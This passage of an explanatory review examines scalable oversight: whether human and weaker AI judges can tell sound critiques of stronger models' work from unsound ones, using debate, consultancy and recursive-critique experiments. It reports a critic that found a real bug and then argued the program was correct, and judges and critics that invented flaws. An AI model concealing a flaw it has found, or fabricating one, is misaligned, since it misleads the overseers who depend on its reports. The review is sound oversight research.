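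People could also understand the known flaws. Contractors had planted every flaw in the misleading summaries and every inserted bug, and had already noticed every natural bug. Saunders and colleagues also thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. These experiments therefore can't show whether people could confirm a flaw that only a superhuman critic would notice.

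Saunders and colleagues suggest studying weaker judges by having people who know more about a subject establish the right answers and people who know less judge with an AI's help. They say experimenters could create this difference by hiring people without expertise or by giving the judges less time, but these would test different things. If AI critiques helped hurried experts, we would still have little reason to expect them to help novices, who may not understand a flaw even when it is pointed out. The experiment would also need to include unsound critiques, to measure how often novices accept them.

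## Can people tell a sound objection from an unsound one?

Suppose an AI critic writes 100 critiques, of which 20 are sound. The judge accepts 80 percent of the sound ones and 40 percent of the unsound ones, so she accepts 16 sound critiques and 32 unsound ones. Only one in three of the critiques she accepts is sound, even though she is twice as likely to accept a sound critique as an unsound one.

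The table shows what happens when one of the three rates changes.

| Critiques that are sound | Confirmation rate | False acceptance rate | Accepted critiques that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 100% | 40% | 38% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 5% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A judge who never misses a real flaw does only slightly better, because she still accepts the 32 unsound critiques. Halving the false acceptance rate helps much more. The judge's rejections are more reliable than her acceptances. In the original example, 48 of the 52 critiques she rejects are unsound.

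The false acceptance rate therefore matters a lot when most critiques are unsound. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported some of the bugs it had invented, so the rate isn't zero even for programmers who can run the code. Most other experiments that show people bad AI output have tested answers or ratings instead of critiques.

### An AI that is right three times in four

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people recruited online four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. People first answered alone, then discussed the question with the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

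People were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. Copying the model's answers would have made them right 75 percent of the time.

The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 conversations in total. People reached the right answer in 72 of these (38 percent) and ended up agreeing with the model's wrong answer in the other 62 percent. Given their overall accuracy, they must have agreed with about 82 percent of its right answers, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well.

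Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how people had managed it. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The other 12 were mostly typing mistakes or lucky guesses. Catching contradictions takes skill, but the researchers warn that it wouldn't work on a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

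Before talking to the model, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better on the questions that the model got wrong. They were also less swayed by the conversation, which typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for people who hadn't read the arguments.

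The argument for the other answer probably worked a bit like a critique of the model's answer. It could only help much on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, so even a gain of 12 points there would have raised the overall score by 3. The result needs repeating because Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Reading both sides also made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall, since confidently trusting a model that is right three times in four usually works well.

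### Searching for evidence can strengthen a wrong belief

These people could consult only the model and spent about seven minutes on each question. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 percent of the time, then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question without using AI tools. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

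In one case, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 said that the two options differed in one word, *klaku* (cry) or *krixa* (scream). The list of suggested questions included looking up both words, which anyone with a Lojban dictionary can do. But experts who reviewed the lists for answers GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

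| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People with GPT-4's answer and its list of questions | 73% |
| People with GPT-4's answer only | 74% |
| Ten people with web search and no AI | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |

On average, the research moved people towards the right answer. But when GPT-4 was wrong, people were more confident in its wrong answer after the research than before. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who were promised $15 for nearly every correct answer.

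Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote some of these people in a shorter version of the paper, also called *Confirmation Bias*. One found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A wrong answer can contain many true statements, which makes that reasoning tempting. Suppose an answer to a legal question rests on five claims, and a reader looks up four and finds them all true. If she picked the four at random, this is good evidence for the answer, because she would probably have come across a false claim if there were one. But if the only claim that could be false is the one that is hardest to look up, and she skipped it, she would have found the other four true whether the answer was right or wrong, so her search should not change her confidence.

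A good critic would have told her to look at the fifth claim. The experiment didn't test that kind of criticism, because each list had six questions and didn't identify a particular claim as false. Even among the questions that GPT-4 marked as high priority, experts expected only 55 percent to help. The study therefore shows how badly a search can go with little or poor guidance, but it provides little evidence about a search that starts from a sound critique.

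The results fit a wider pattern in research on people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task. When the AI was better, as it is for a judge who needs a stronger critic, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

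### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2022. People answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to look through. They could chat with an AI assistant about both kinds of question.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
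| AI alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

The experiment had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each group because those two did better alone than the AI did and so weren't weak judges. They also told people the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't get.

Participants said they had cross-examined the AI, for example by clearing its memory and asking again. This may not explain their success, because when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that longer conversations about the exam questions tended to go worse. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, people did best when they didn't consult the AI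 at all.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. This can work surprisingly well without anyone evaluating the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to half of the questions, and the AI is right on 60 percent of questions, both overall and among the ones she doesn't know. She gets 50 percent from her own knowledge and another 30 percent by deferring to the AI, so together they score 80 percent without her catching any of the AI's mistakes on questions she couldn't answer herself.

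The benefit shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the same method raises accuracy to 97.5 percent, and every remaining error is on a question where the judge had to rely on what the AI told her. Scalable oversight is supposed to catch those errors.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this method. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. Recchia and colleagues say only that deferring likely contributed to the result.

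Participants were also overconfident. Bowman and colleagues combined their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to question them.

The length of the conversation made no difference for the stories. People hadn't read them before, so they rarely knew an answer in advance. One participant found it most reliable to ask the AI to quote the part of the story that contained the answer, then check the quotation. That is much closer to confirming a named flaw, because the AI points to a passage and the person decides what it shows.

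### Opposing arguments about a story

Several experiments on debate have used stories this way. The speakers know the story and the judge doesn't, so the judge is weaker even if everyone is equally clever.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story. Professional writers had written a short argument for each answer and chosen up to three supporting passages. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments.

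Workers did worst with the story alone and best with passages that showed them where to look, without arguments about what to conclude. In a survey afterwards, a quarter said they had mistrusted the arguments. Those who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

The writers in this experiment didn't respond to each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out a flaw. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues hired writers to rebut each argument. Sixteen judges, chosen because they had done well in a trial run, had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer.

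| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passages, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Passages only, guessing discouraged | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passages, arguments and rebuttals, guessing discouraged | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

In one of the most direct tests of whether people benefit from hearing sound and unsound objections side by side, none of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

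An example from the study suggests why. The question is what an alien spaceship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer attacking the wrong answer objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This objection is sound, but the judge would have to search the whole story to confirm it. The writer attacking the right answer objects that it hides the masters' ill intent, and quotes a passage in which someone compares the passengers to trapped rabbits. This objection is unsound, but the judge can find the quotation at once.

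The judge who checks the quotation learns that the words are in the story, but not that the masters are bounty hunters, which the objection needs to show. The evidence for an unsound objection can therefore be easier to check than the evidence for a sound one.

Quotations matter even more when the judge can't see the text. Software can check each quotation against the source and mark it as genuine, which stops speakers from making up evidence. Speakers can still mislead the judge by quoting a genuine sentence out of context, but an opponent can reply by quoting the sentence that comes next.

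Other experiments have been more favourable to debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. More skilled speakers made debate work better and consultancy work worse. Recchia and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues also found that debate worked better than consultancy. In that study, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, which made them less accurate.

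These results are consistent with those of Parrish and colleagues because they measure debate against a different baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always sides with the consultant will be right only half the time. That isn't hard for debate to beat, since a second speaker at least warns the judge that there is another side. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with showing judges the key passages without any speakers. Those judges got about three quarters of the answers right, which was much harder to improve on.

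The favourable studies show that an opponent protects people from a persuasive speaker who is wrong. That is valuable, especially if AI systems become more persuasive. But the studies don't show that people judge better after hearing both speakers than with good evidence alone.

An opponent may also limit overconfidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from only one speaker. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose 20.0 percent with consultancy and 9.9 percent with debate.

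### Errors planted in an AI's ratings

Explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which simple explanations generally had this effect, and so made the joint decisions of people and the AI worse. People also did worse if they saw the AI's answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. Some of Bowman's participants preferred to ask the AI for separate facts first, so that a false answer wouldn't influence how they read the question.

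Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, built this precaution into an experiment on rating teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos on science, mathematics and computing, and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They saw an AI's scores and reasons only after giving their own scores. They then rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could change their own scores.

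The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were at least two points off. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. After they removed unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained.

The raters disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. Unfairly harsh scores are the nearest thing in this experiment to unsound critiques, and the raters noticed 40 percent of them, compared with 51 percent of unfairly generous scores. They noticed large errors more often, catching 55 percent of the scores that were four points off and 29 percent of those that were two points off.

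Unsound critiques could be harder to catch in real work. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that people could verify from the video, without outside knowledge. If an objection depends on a rule the judge doesn't know, rewatching the video won't help the judge check it.

The planted errors had little effect, however, because the raters rarely changed their scores. They revised 21 percent of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct AI score. Only 17 percent of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards it. Committing to a score first may have protected the raters, but it could also make people ignore sound objections.

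One of the AI's real criticisms shows the harm that could do. A biology video placed DNA copying in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but it happens before division begins. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI pointed out the mistake, which anyone can confirm with a biology textbook but not from the video alone.

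Overall, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's genuine scores. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, which can't be separated out because nobody rated the videos twice without the AI. The researcher who decided the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, and the improvement is smaller when measured against the raters' original consensus.

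### From answers and ratings to critiques

In the debate experiments, judges heard objections but only had to pick an answer, so the results don't include a confirmation rate or a false acceptance rate. The experiments by Recchia and Dong allow rough estimates of both rates, but for an AI's answers and ratings rather than for objections. The students in Trouche and colleagues' experiment came closer to judging critiques, because they read arguments against their own answers to problems like the bat and the ball.

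The last column of the table applies each pair of rates to the opening example, in which only 20 percent of critiques are sound.

| Judges | What they judged | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Share of accepted critiques that would be sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia's online participants | An AI's answer | 82% | 62% | 25% |
| Dong's raters | An AI's score | 90% | 56% | 29% |
| Trouche's students | An argument against their own answer | 45% | 0% | 100% |

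For Dong's raters, "accepted" means only that they didn't disagree, so it includes scores they felt neutral about. The students accepted no unsound critiques, but there were only 35 cases. Even if their true acceptance rate were 8 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. At that rate, about 58 percent of the critiques they accepted would be sound, which is still twice the share for the other two groups.

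The students rejected more than half of the right arguments, while the other groups accepted most arguments, right or wrong. This is surely partly because the students could check a bat-and-ball argument by adding two numbers. Recchia's participants had no such check for a question about evidence law, so they had to rely largely on how trustworthy the AI seemed.

Their trust was reasonable, because they knew that the AI's answers were usually right. It would be a mistake to trust its critiques for the same reason. Suppose an AI answers 95 percent of questions correctly, and a developer has a critic argue that every answer is wrong. However capable the critic is, at least 95 percent of its objections will be unsound, and a judge who accepts them only because the critic is a very good model will be wrong at least that often.

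## What do weaker AI judges do with a correct objection?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use AI models as judges instead. AI judges are also convenient to experiment on, because a researcher can show a model the same answer with and without a critique, and the first judgment won't affect the second.

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct recent experiment of this kind. They paired five strong models with five weaker judges, and adding a critic helped three of the judges.

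### Five pairs of models

In each pair, the strong model wrote an answer to a problem, and a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The weaker model then read the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. Consultancy worked the same way, but without the critic.

Every problem had a known answer. Most were from programming contests, where a program counts as right if it passes a set of hidden tests. The others were logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

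| Strong model | Judge | Problems | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 programs | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 120 puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 120 puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 976 programs | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points |
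| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 976 programs | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |

The last two results could easily be due to chance. They don't rule out a small benefit, since the experiment could only reliably detect gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. The estimated gains on the puzzles are imprecise because there were few puzzles, and for Opus the plausible range is 6 to 26 points.

The points are on a scale called macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. Each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", gets its own F1 score:

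F1 = 2 × times the judge used the verdict correctly ÷ (times the judge used it + times it was the correct verdict)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts every answer is 75 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43 because its F1 is 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". A judge that accepts 70 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 85 percent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

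Gains in macro-F1 can therefore exceed the gains in accuracy. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose by 14 points, while the share of wrong verdicts fell from 19.5 to 12.1 percent.

### What the critic changed

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic mainly led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers, which is the kind of improvement that matters most for training. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3 percent of all answers after consultancy and 8.3 percent after debate. The judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

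Consultancy had a different effect on the puzzles. A judge who read the consultant's defence as well as the answer rejected far fewer right answers, but accepted more wrong ones, than a judge who saw only the answer. An explanation can make a rule more convincing whether or not the rule is correct.

Almost all of the critic's effect came from its first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later replies, the three judges gave the same verdict as before 94 to 99 percent of the time. Adding a second consultant to the two Qwen pairs didn't close the gap, so the benefit on those problems didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

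The table gives the share of wrong verdicts, calculated from the error counts in the paper. These results don't yet show that the judges confirmed the critic's objections.

| Pair | Judge with the answer only | Judge after consultancy | Critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair | 21.7% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Opus | 37.0% | 30.3% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
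| gpt-oss | 16.7% | 18.1% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Smaller Qwen pair | 25.1% | 23.6% | 23.7% | 22.4% |

In the first three pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so it would have done roughly as well by copying the critic's verdicts. A developer who only wanted accurate verdicts could have used the critic alone.

Copying would have worked because these critics were usually right when they objected. In the first three pairs, 85 to 97 percent of their objections were to wrong answers. Nobody had trained the critics to mislead, and their instructions rewarded them for being right. A judge that checks objections would be more valuable with a deceptive critic, but the experiment didn't include one.

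### Did the judges check?

Elasky and colleagues infer that a critic helps if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critique as a claim to check instead of taking it on trust.

Debate didn't help in two of the five pairs, where the judge was already about as good as the critic and so had little to learn. The strong model was better at judging answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

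To assess the second condition, another model, Claude Opus, read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and decided whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or constructing a test.

| Judge | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
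| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Each range covers two versions of the experiment, one with the full arguments and one without the later speeches. The fall for gpt-oss-20B is far too large to be due to chance. It happened even though the judge was told to trace the program before giving a verdict, at least in the one gpt-oss debate that the paper prints.

The same debate suggests another reason for the fall. Before any speeches, the critic's assessment was the single word "DISAGREE". In another printed debate, the larger Qwen critic gave a long account of the inputs it had tried. If these examples are typical, gpt-oss-20B had no specific objection to check in the version without speeches, where it checked only 16 percent of the time. It could still have checked the program itself.

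Nobody has compared Claude Opus's classifications with a person's. A judge can also write something that looks like checking without testing anything that matters. The large differences between judges are more believable than the exact percentages.

Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters without the other. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the conditions from that of general ability, because the three pairs that benefited were the most capable. With only five pairs, their explanation remains a reasonable hypothesis.

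Another test supports the first condition. A stronger judge, the same model that had written the arguments, judged the larger Qwen pair's debates. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 after debate, compared with the original judge's 0.83, and 0.81 after consultancy, compared with 0.69. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to 3. The more able judge benefited less, which is hard to explain if ability alone determines how much a critic helps. The test doesn't show whether checking matters.

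### A tree that can't exist

In one programming problem, the program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that this is impossible. A tree is a set of points, called nodes, joined in a hierarchy with one root at the top. Each node's subtree is made up of that node and everything below it.

The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The sum is therefore at least

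n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, so a request for n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible. But the program only rejects sums below n. Since 3 is not below 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose sum is 5.

Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and a trivial case with two nodes, filled a table with ticks, and accepted the program. After the debate, it derived the bound, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. This took much less skill than writing a correct program.

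Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic supplying an objection and a judge confirming it, but in the full transcript in their appendix, the critic argues throughout for its official position that the program is correct. The 2n − 1 bound appears only in rough working that the critic's first speech apparently included by accident. There the critic works out the bound and notes that the program may break it. It then returns to its instructions not to change position and writes, "I must argue that the solution handles these cases".

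In one way, this makes the example better evidence that a flaw is easy to check once it is named. A judge who deferred to the critic would have accepted the program, so this judge must have relied on the argument or found the bound itself. But the example is poor evidence that critics will point out the flaws they find, because this critic found a real flaw and then defended the program against it.

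Something similar happened in one of the puzzles. After consultancy, the judge accepted an answer with 165 wrong cells because it checked only the parts the consultant had discussed. In the debate, the critic objected that the answer contained a second copy of the input grid, then dropped the point. The judge returned to the objection, checked it against all five worked examples, and rejected the answer.

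### A safeguard that was there after all

Elasky and colleagues' main example of failure comes from the gpt-oss pair. The problem uses a square grid where each move is one step horizontally or vertically. The program has to find the fewest points to block so that nothing within distance *n* of the centre can reach anything farther away. It takes the smallest power of two that is at least *n* and prints four times that number.

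In Elasky and colleagues' account, the critic rightly pointed out that the program fails when n = 0. The right answer is 1, because the centre itself has to be blocked, but the program prints 4. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence. They say the code has no such rule and the judge invented it.

The published transcript contradicts this. The code shown to the judge does print 1 when *n* is 0. The critic wrongly claimed that the program prints 4 × *n*, so its objection was unsound and the judge was right to dismiss it.

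The program is wrong for a different reason, which neither speaker mentioned. When n = 10 it prints 64, but 56 blocked points are enough. They are (10, 0), (9, 1), (9, 2), (9, 3), (9, 4), (8, 5), (8, 6), (7, 7) and their mirror images. These are all the points within distance 10 that have a neighbour more than 10 away, so any path out has to cross one of them. The judge's table gives 64 as the expected answer for n = 10, apparently because the judge calculated it with the program's own formula.

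So the critic reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The judge refuted that reason and then accepted the program, but a program can still be wrong when an objection to it is bad. The example doesn't show a judge ignoring a sound critique, which is what Elasky and colleagues intended it to show. It does show that counting how often a critic's verdicts are right can overstate how often its critiques are sound. Since the published description of this debate was mistaken, a person should check a sample of the verdicts behind the checking rates.

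### Judges can invent flaws too

In a clearer case of an AI judge making something up, the larger Qwen judge rejected a correct program that both speakers had called correct. The judge claimed that a line that changes an entry in a list would overwrite the wrong entry whenever the position was −1, which in Python means the last entry. But the line just above allows the change only when the position is not −1.

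The judge's instructions to distrust the model defending the answer and to build its own test before reaching a verdict may have encouraged this. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 after debate. That cut the gain from debate from 14 points to 7. The smaller gain is the better estimate for this pair, because about half of the original gain came from instructions that had made the judge worse without a critic.

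Removing the instructions didn't help every judge. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the software could then read fewer of its verdicts. A developer therefore can't assume that telling a judge to be more sceptical will make it check more carefully.

Critics also invented flaws in correct programs. In one debate, the critic traced a program step by step but left out an instruction that reduces a counter, and so got the wrong output. When the other speaker pointed out the missing instruction, the critic repeated the same trace. On programs, critics wrongly objected to 3 to 11 percent of all answers, compared with less than 2 percent on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace is easier to make plausible because the judge can't run the code. Letting the judge run it would remove that problem.

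### Bad reasoning with the right answer

Elasky and colleagues also tried debates on mathematics problems, but left them out of their main results. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and the strong model often reached a right answer through reasoning that made no sense. In these cases, a critic could point out a real flaw and the judge could confirm it, but the judge would still be wrong to reject the answer.

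In one example, the model had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. It assumed which sequence would produce the maximum, and the critic accepted this without proof, though the final answer was correct. In another, about sharing sweets among 25 students, the model wrongly answered 300. The critic approved the calculation, having checked the arithmetic but not whether the model had understood the question.

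The models might have memorized the answers to well-known problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* by collecting olympiad problems released in the previous few months. The models still reached right answers through nonsensical steps, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To deal with this problem of materiality, Elasky and colleagues suggest marking the reasoning against a list of separate requirements. A confirmed flaw in one step would then count against that step, whatever the final answer was.

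Judges sometimes appear to be wrong because the answer key is wrong. In an earlier experiment on a collection called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90 percent of the programs that failed the tests after debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the problems and tests. One problem asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, so a series from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic who said that a ten-entry program would fail the test was correct, even though the program did what the problem asked. An AI review flagged quality problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so the main experiment used a different collection.

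### Older experiments

Earlier studies used models that are well out of date, so their results are best read as history. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks. Elasky and colleagues summarize the effects as weak or absent when the judge could see all the relevant information. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, emphasize that debate generally did better than consultancy, especially when debaters could choose which answer to defend. Both summaries can be true if the benefit was common but small.

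Kenton and colleagues always made the second speaker oppose the first, while Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree. When the first speaker was right, Kenton and colleagues' second speaker had to attack a correct answer, so their judge heard more unsound objections. Elasky and colleagues' larger gains may therefore come from the critic's freedom to agree as well as from better models.

A 2023 study by Tyen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pointing out a flaw. Language models at the time were poor at finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often correct the answer when given the mistake's location. This supports the idea that finding a flaw is a separate task from correcting it, and a harder one. However, the models had to repair the reasoning, not decide whether an objection was sound. Because the locations they received were correct, a model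 that accepted every one would have done well.

### What experts marked in FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* is a collection of questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with long solutions, some flawed. Experts recorded what was wrong with the flawed solutions, so researchers can test whether a model finds the actual flaw or only guesses that there is one. For the hardest science questions, specialists (most with doctorates) rewrote many of the wrong solutions to make the errors harder for non-experts to notice.

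Recchia and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. On the science questions, o3-mini rejected 96 percent of the flawed solutions but named the expert's error in only 62 percent. GPT-4o rejected 75 percent and named the error in 41 percent. Like the model Saunders and colleagues tested, both sometimes rejected a bad answer without being able to say what was wrong with it.

o3-mini also rejected more than 40 percent of the correct science solutions. Used as a critic on an equal mix of correct and flawed solutions, it would have named the expert's error in fewer than half of its objections. That understates its ability somewhat, because another model decided whether its description matched the expert's, and a different but genuine flaw would have counted as a miss.

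One test on the programming problems comes closer to a judge's job. GPT-4 wrote arguments that a program works or that it has a bug. The judge read the problem, the program and one argument, and decided whether the argument reached the right conclusion. The last column shows what share of accepted arguments would be right if one in five of all the arguments were right, as in the earlier comparison of human judges.

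| Judge | Accepted right arguments | Accepted wrong arguments | Share of accepted arguments that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 26% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 35% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 10% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 13% | 64% |
| A human programmer | 93% | 8% | 74% |

Even these old models could tell correct arguments from wrong ones, and the best did so nearly as well as the programmer. Llama and GPT-4o accepted far too many wrong arguments to be useful when most objections are unsound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead rejected more than half of the correct ones.

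These are only rough substitutes for confirmation and false acceptance rates, since some of the arguments defended the program instead of criticizing it. GPT-4 was also older than any of the judges, so the test doesn't show how a weak judge handles objections from a much stronger critic.

Judges had far more trouble with arguments that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Experts found problems in about half of GPT-4's arguments for the right conclusion. When the AI judges had to say what was wrong with such an argument, they matched an expert's description at most 24 percent of the time. A second human expert matched it only 26 percent of the time, so people may disagree about what counts as a flaw when the conclusion is right.

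In one of the examples, a program has to print the heights of the three tallest mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before. GPT-4 noticed the line that does this, called it unnecessary, and concluded that it didn't affect the result. But if the three tallest mountains are 900, 900 and 800 metres high, the program prints only 900 and 800. Pointing to the line alone would have told GPT-4 nothing new, whereas a critic who supplied those three heights would have given it a certificate.

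## If a critique is too hard to check, is a critique of it easier?

A judge who can't check a critique could ask another critic to assess it, and then judge that assessment instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose doing this repeatedly. They reason that writing a critique is a kind of generation, so if evaluation is easier than generation, judging a critique should be easier than writing one. Judging a critique of a critique should be easier still, and so on. They compare this to a company whose managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments instead of checking the details themselves.

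### How the levels work

At every level, a person gives an answer to the original question and explains it. What changes is how much they read first.

| Level | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| Answer | The question |
| Critique | The question and two answers |
| Critique of critiques | All of that and two critiques |
| Third-order critique | All of that and two critiques of critiques |

A "critique" here compares two worked solutions and doesn't have to name a flaw. It can agree with both solutions or reject both.

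One of the paper's examples is a reading question about traditional crafts that asks which option the passage doesn't support. One person chooses A. Another chooses B, because it mentions medical pots and the passage mentions only household ones. Two critics compare these answers and both choose B, and the sample critique of critiques agrees with them. By that level nobody disagrees, and anyone can confirm the answer by comparing one phrase in option B with one in the passage.

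### When people judged people's work

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates and gave them five multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level and could not look anything up.

Later levels use more work, so they might do better for that reason alone. A critique needs two answers as well as the critique itself, which makes three pieces of work. A critique of critiques needs five pieces and a third-order critique needs seven. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with two kinds of vote:

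- An **equal-effort vote** takes the most common answer from the same amount of work at a lower level. For a critique of critiques, that means five plain answers, or three critiques of the same two answers.
- A **naive vote** takes the most common answer among everything the judge has read, and breaks ties at random.

| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
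|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 84% | 85% |

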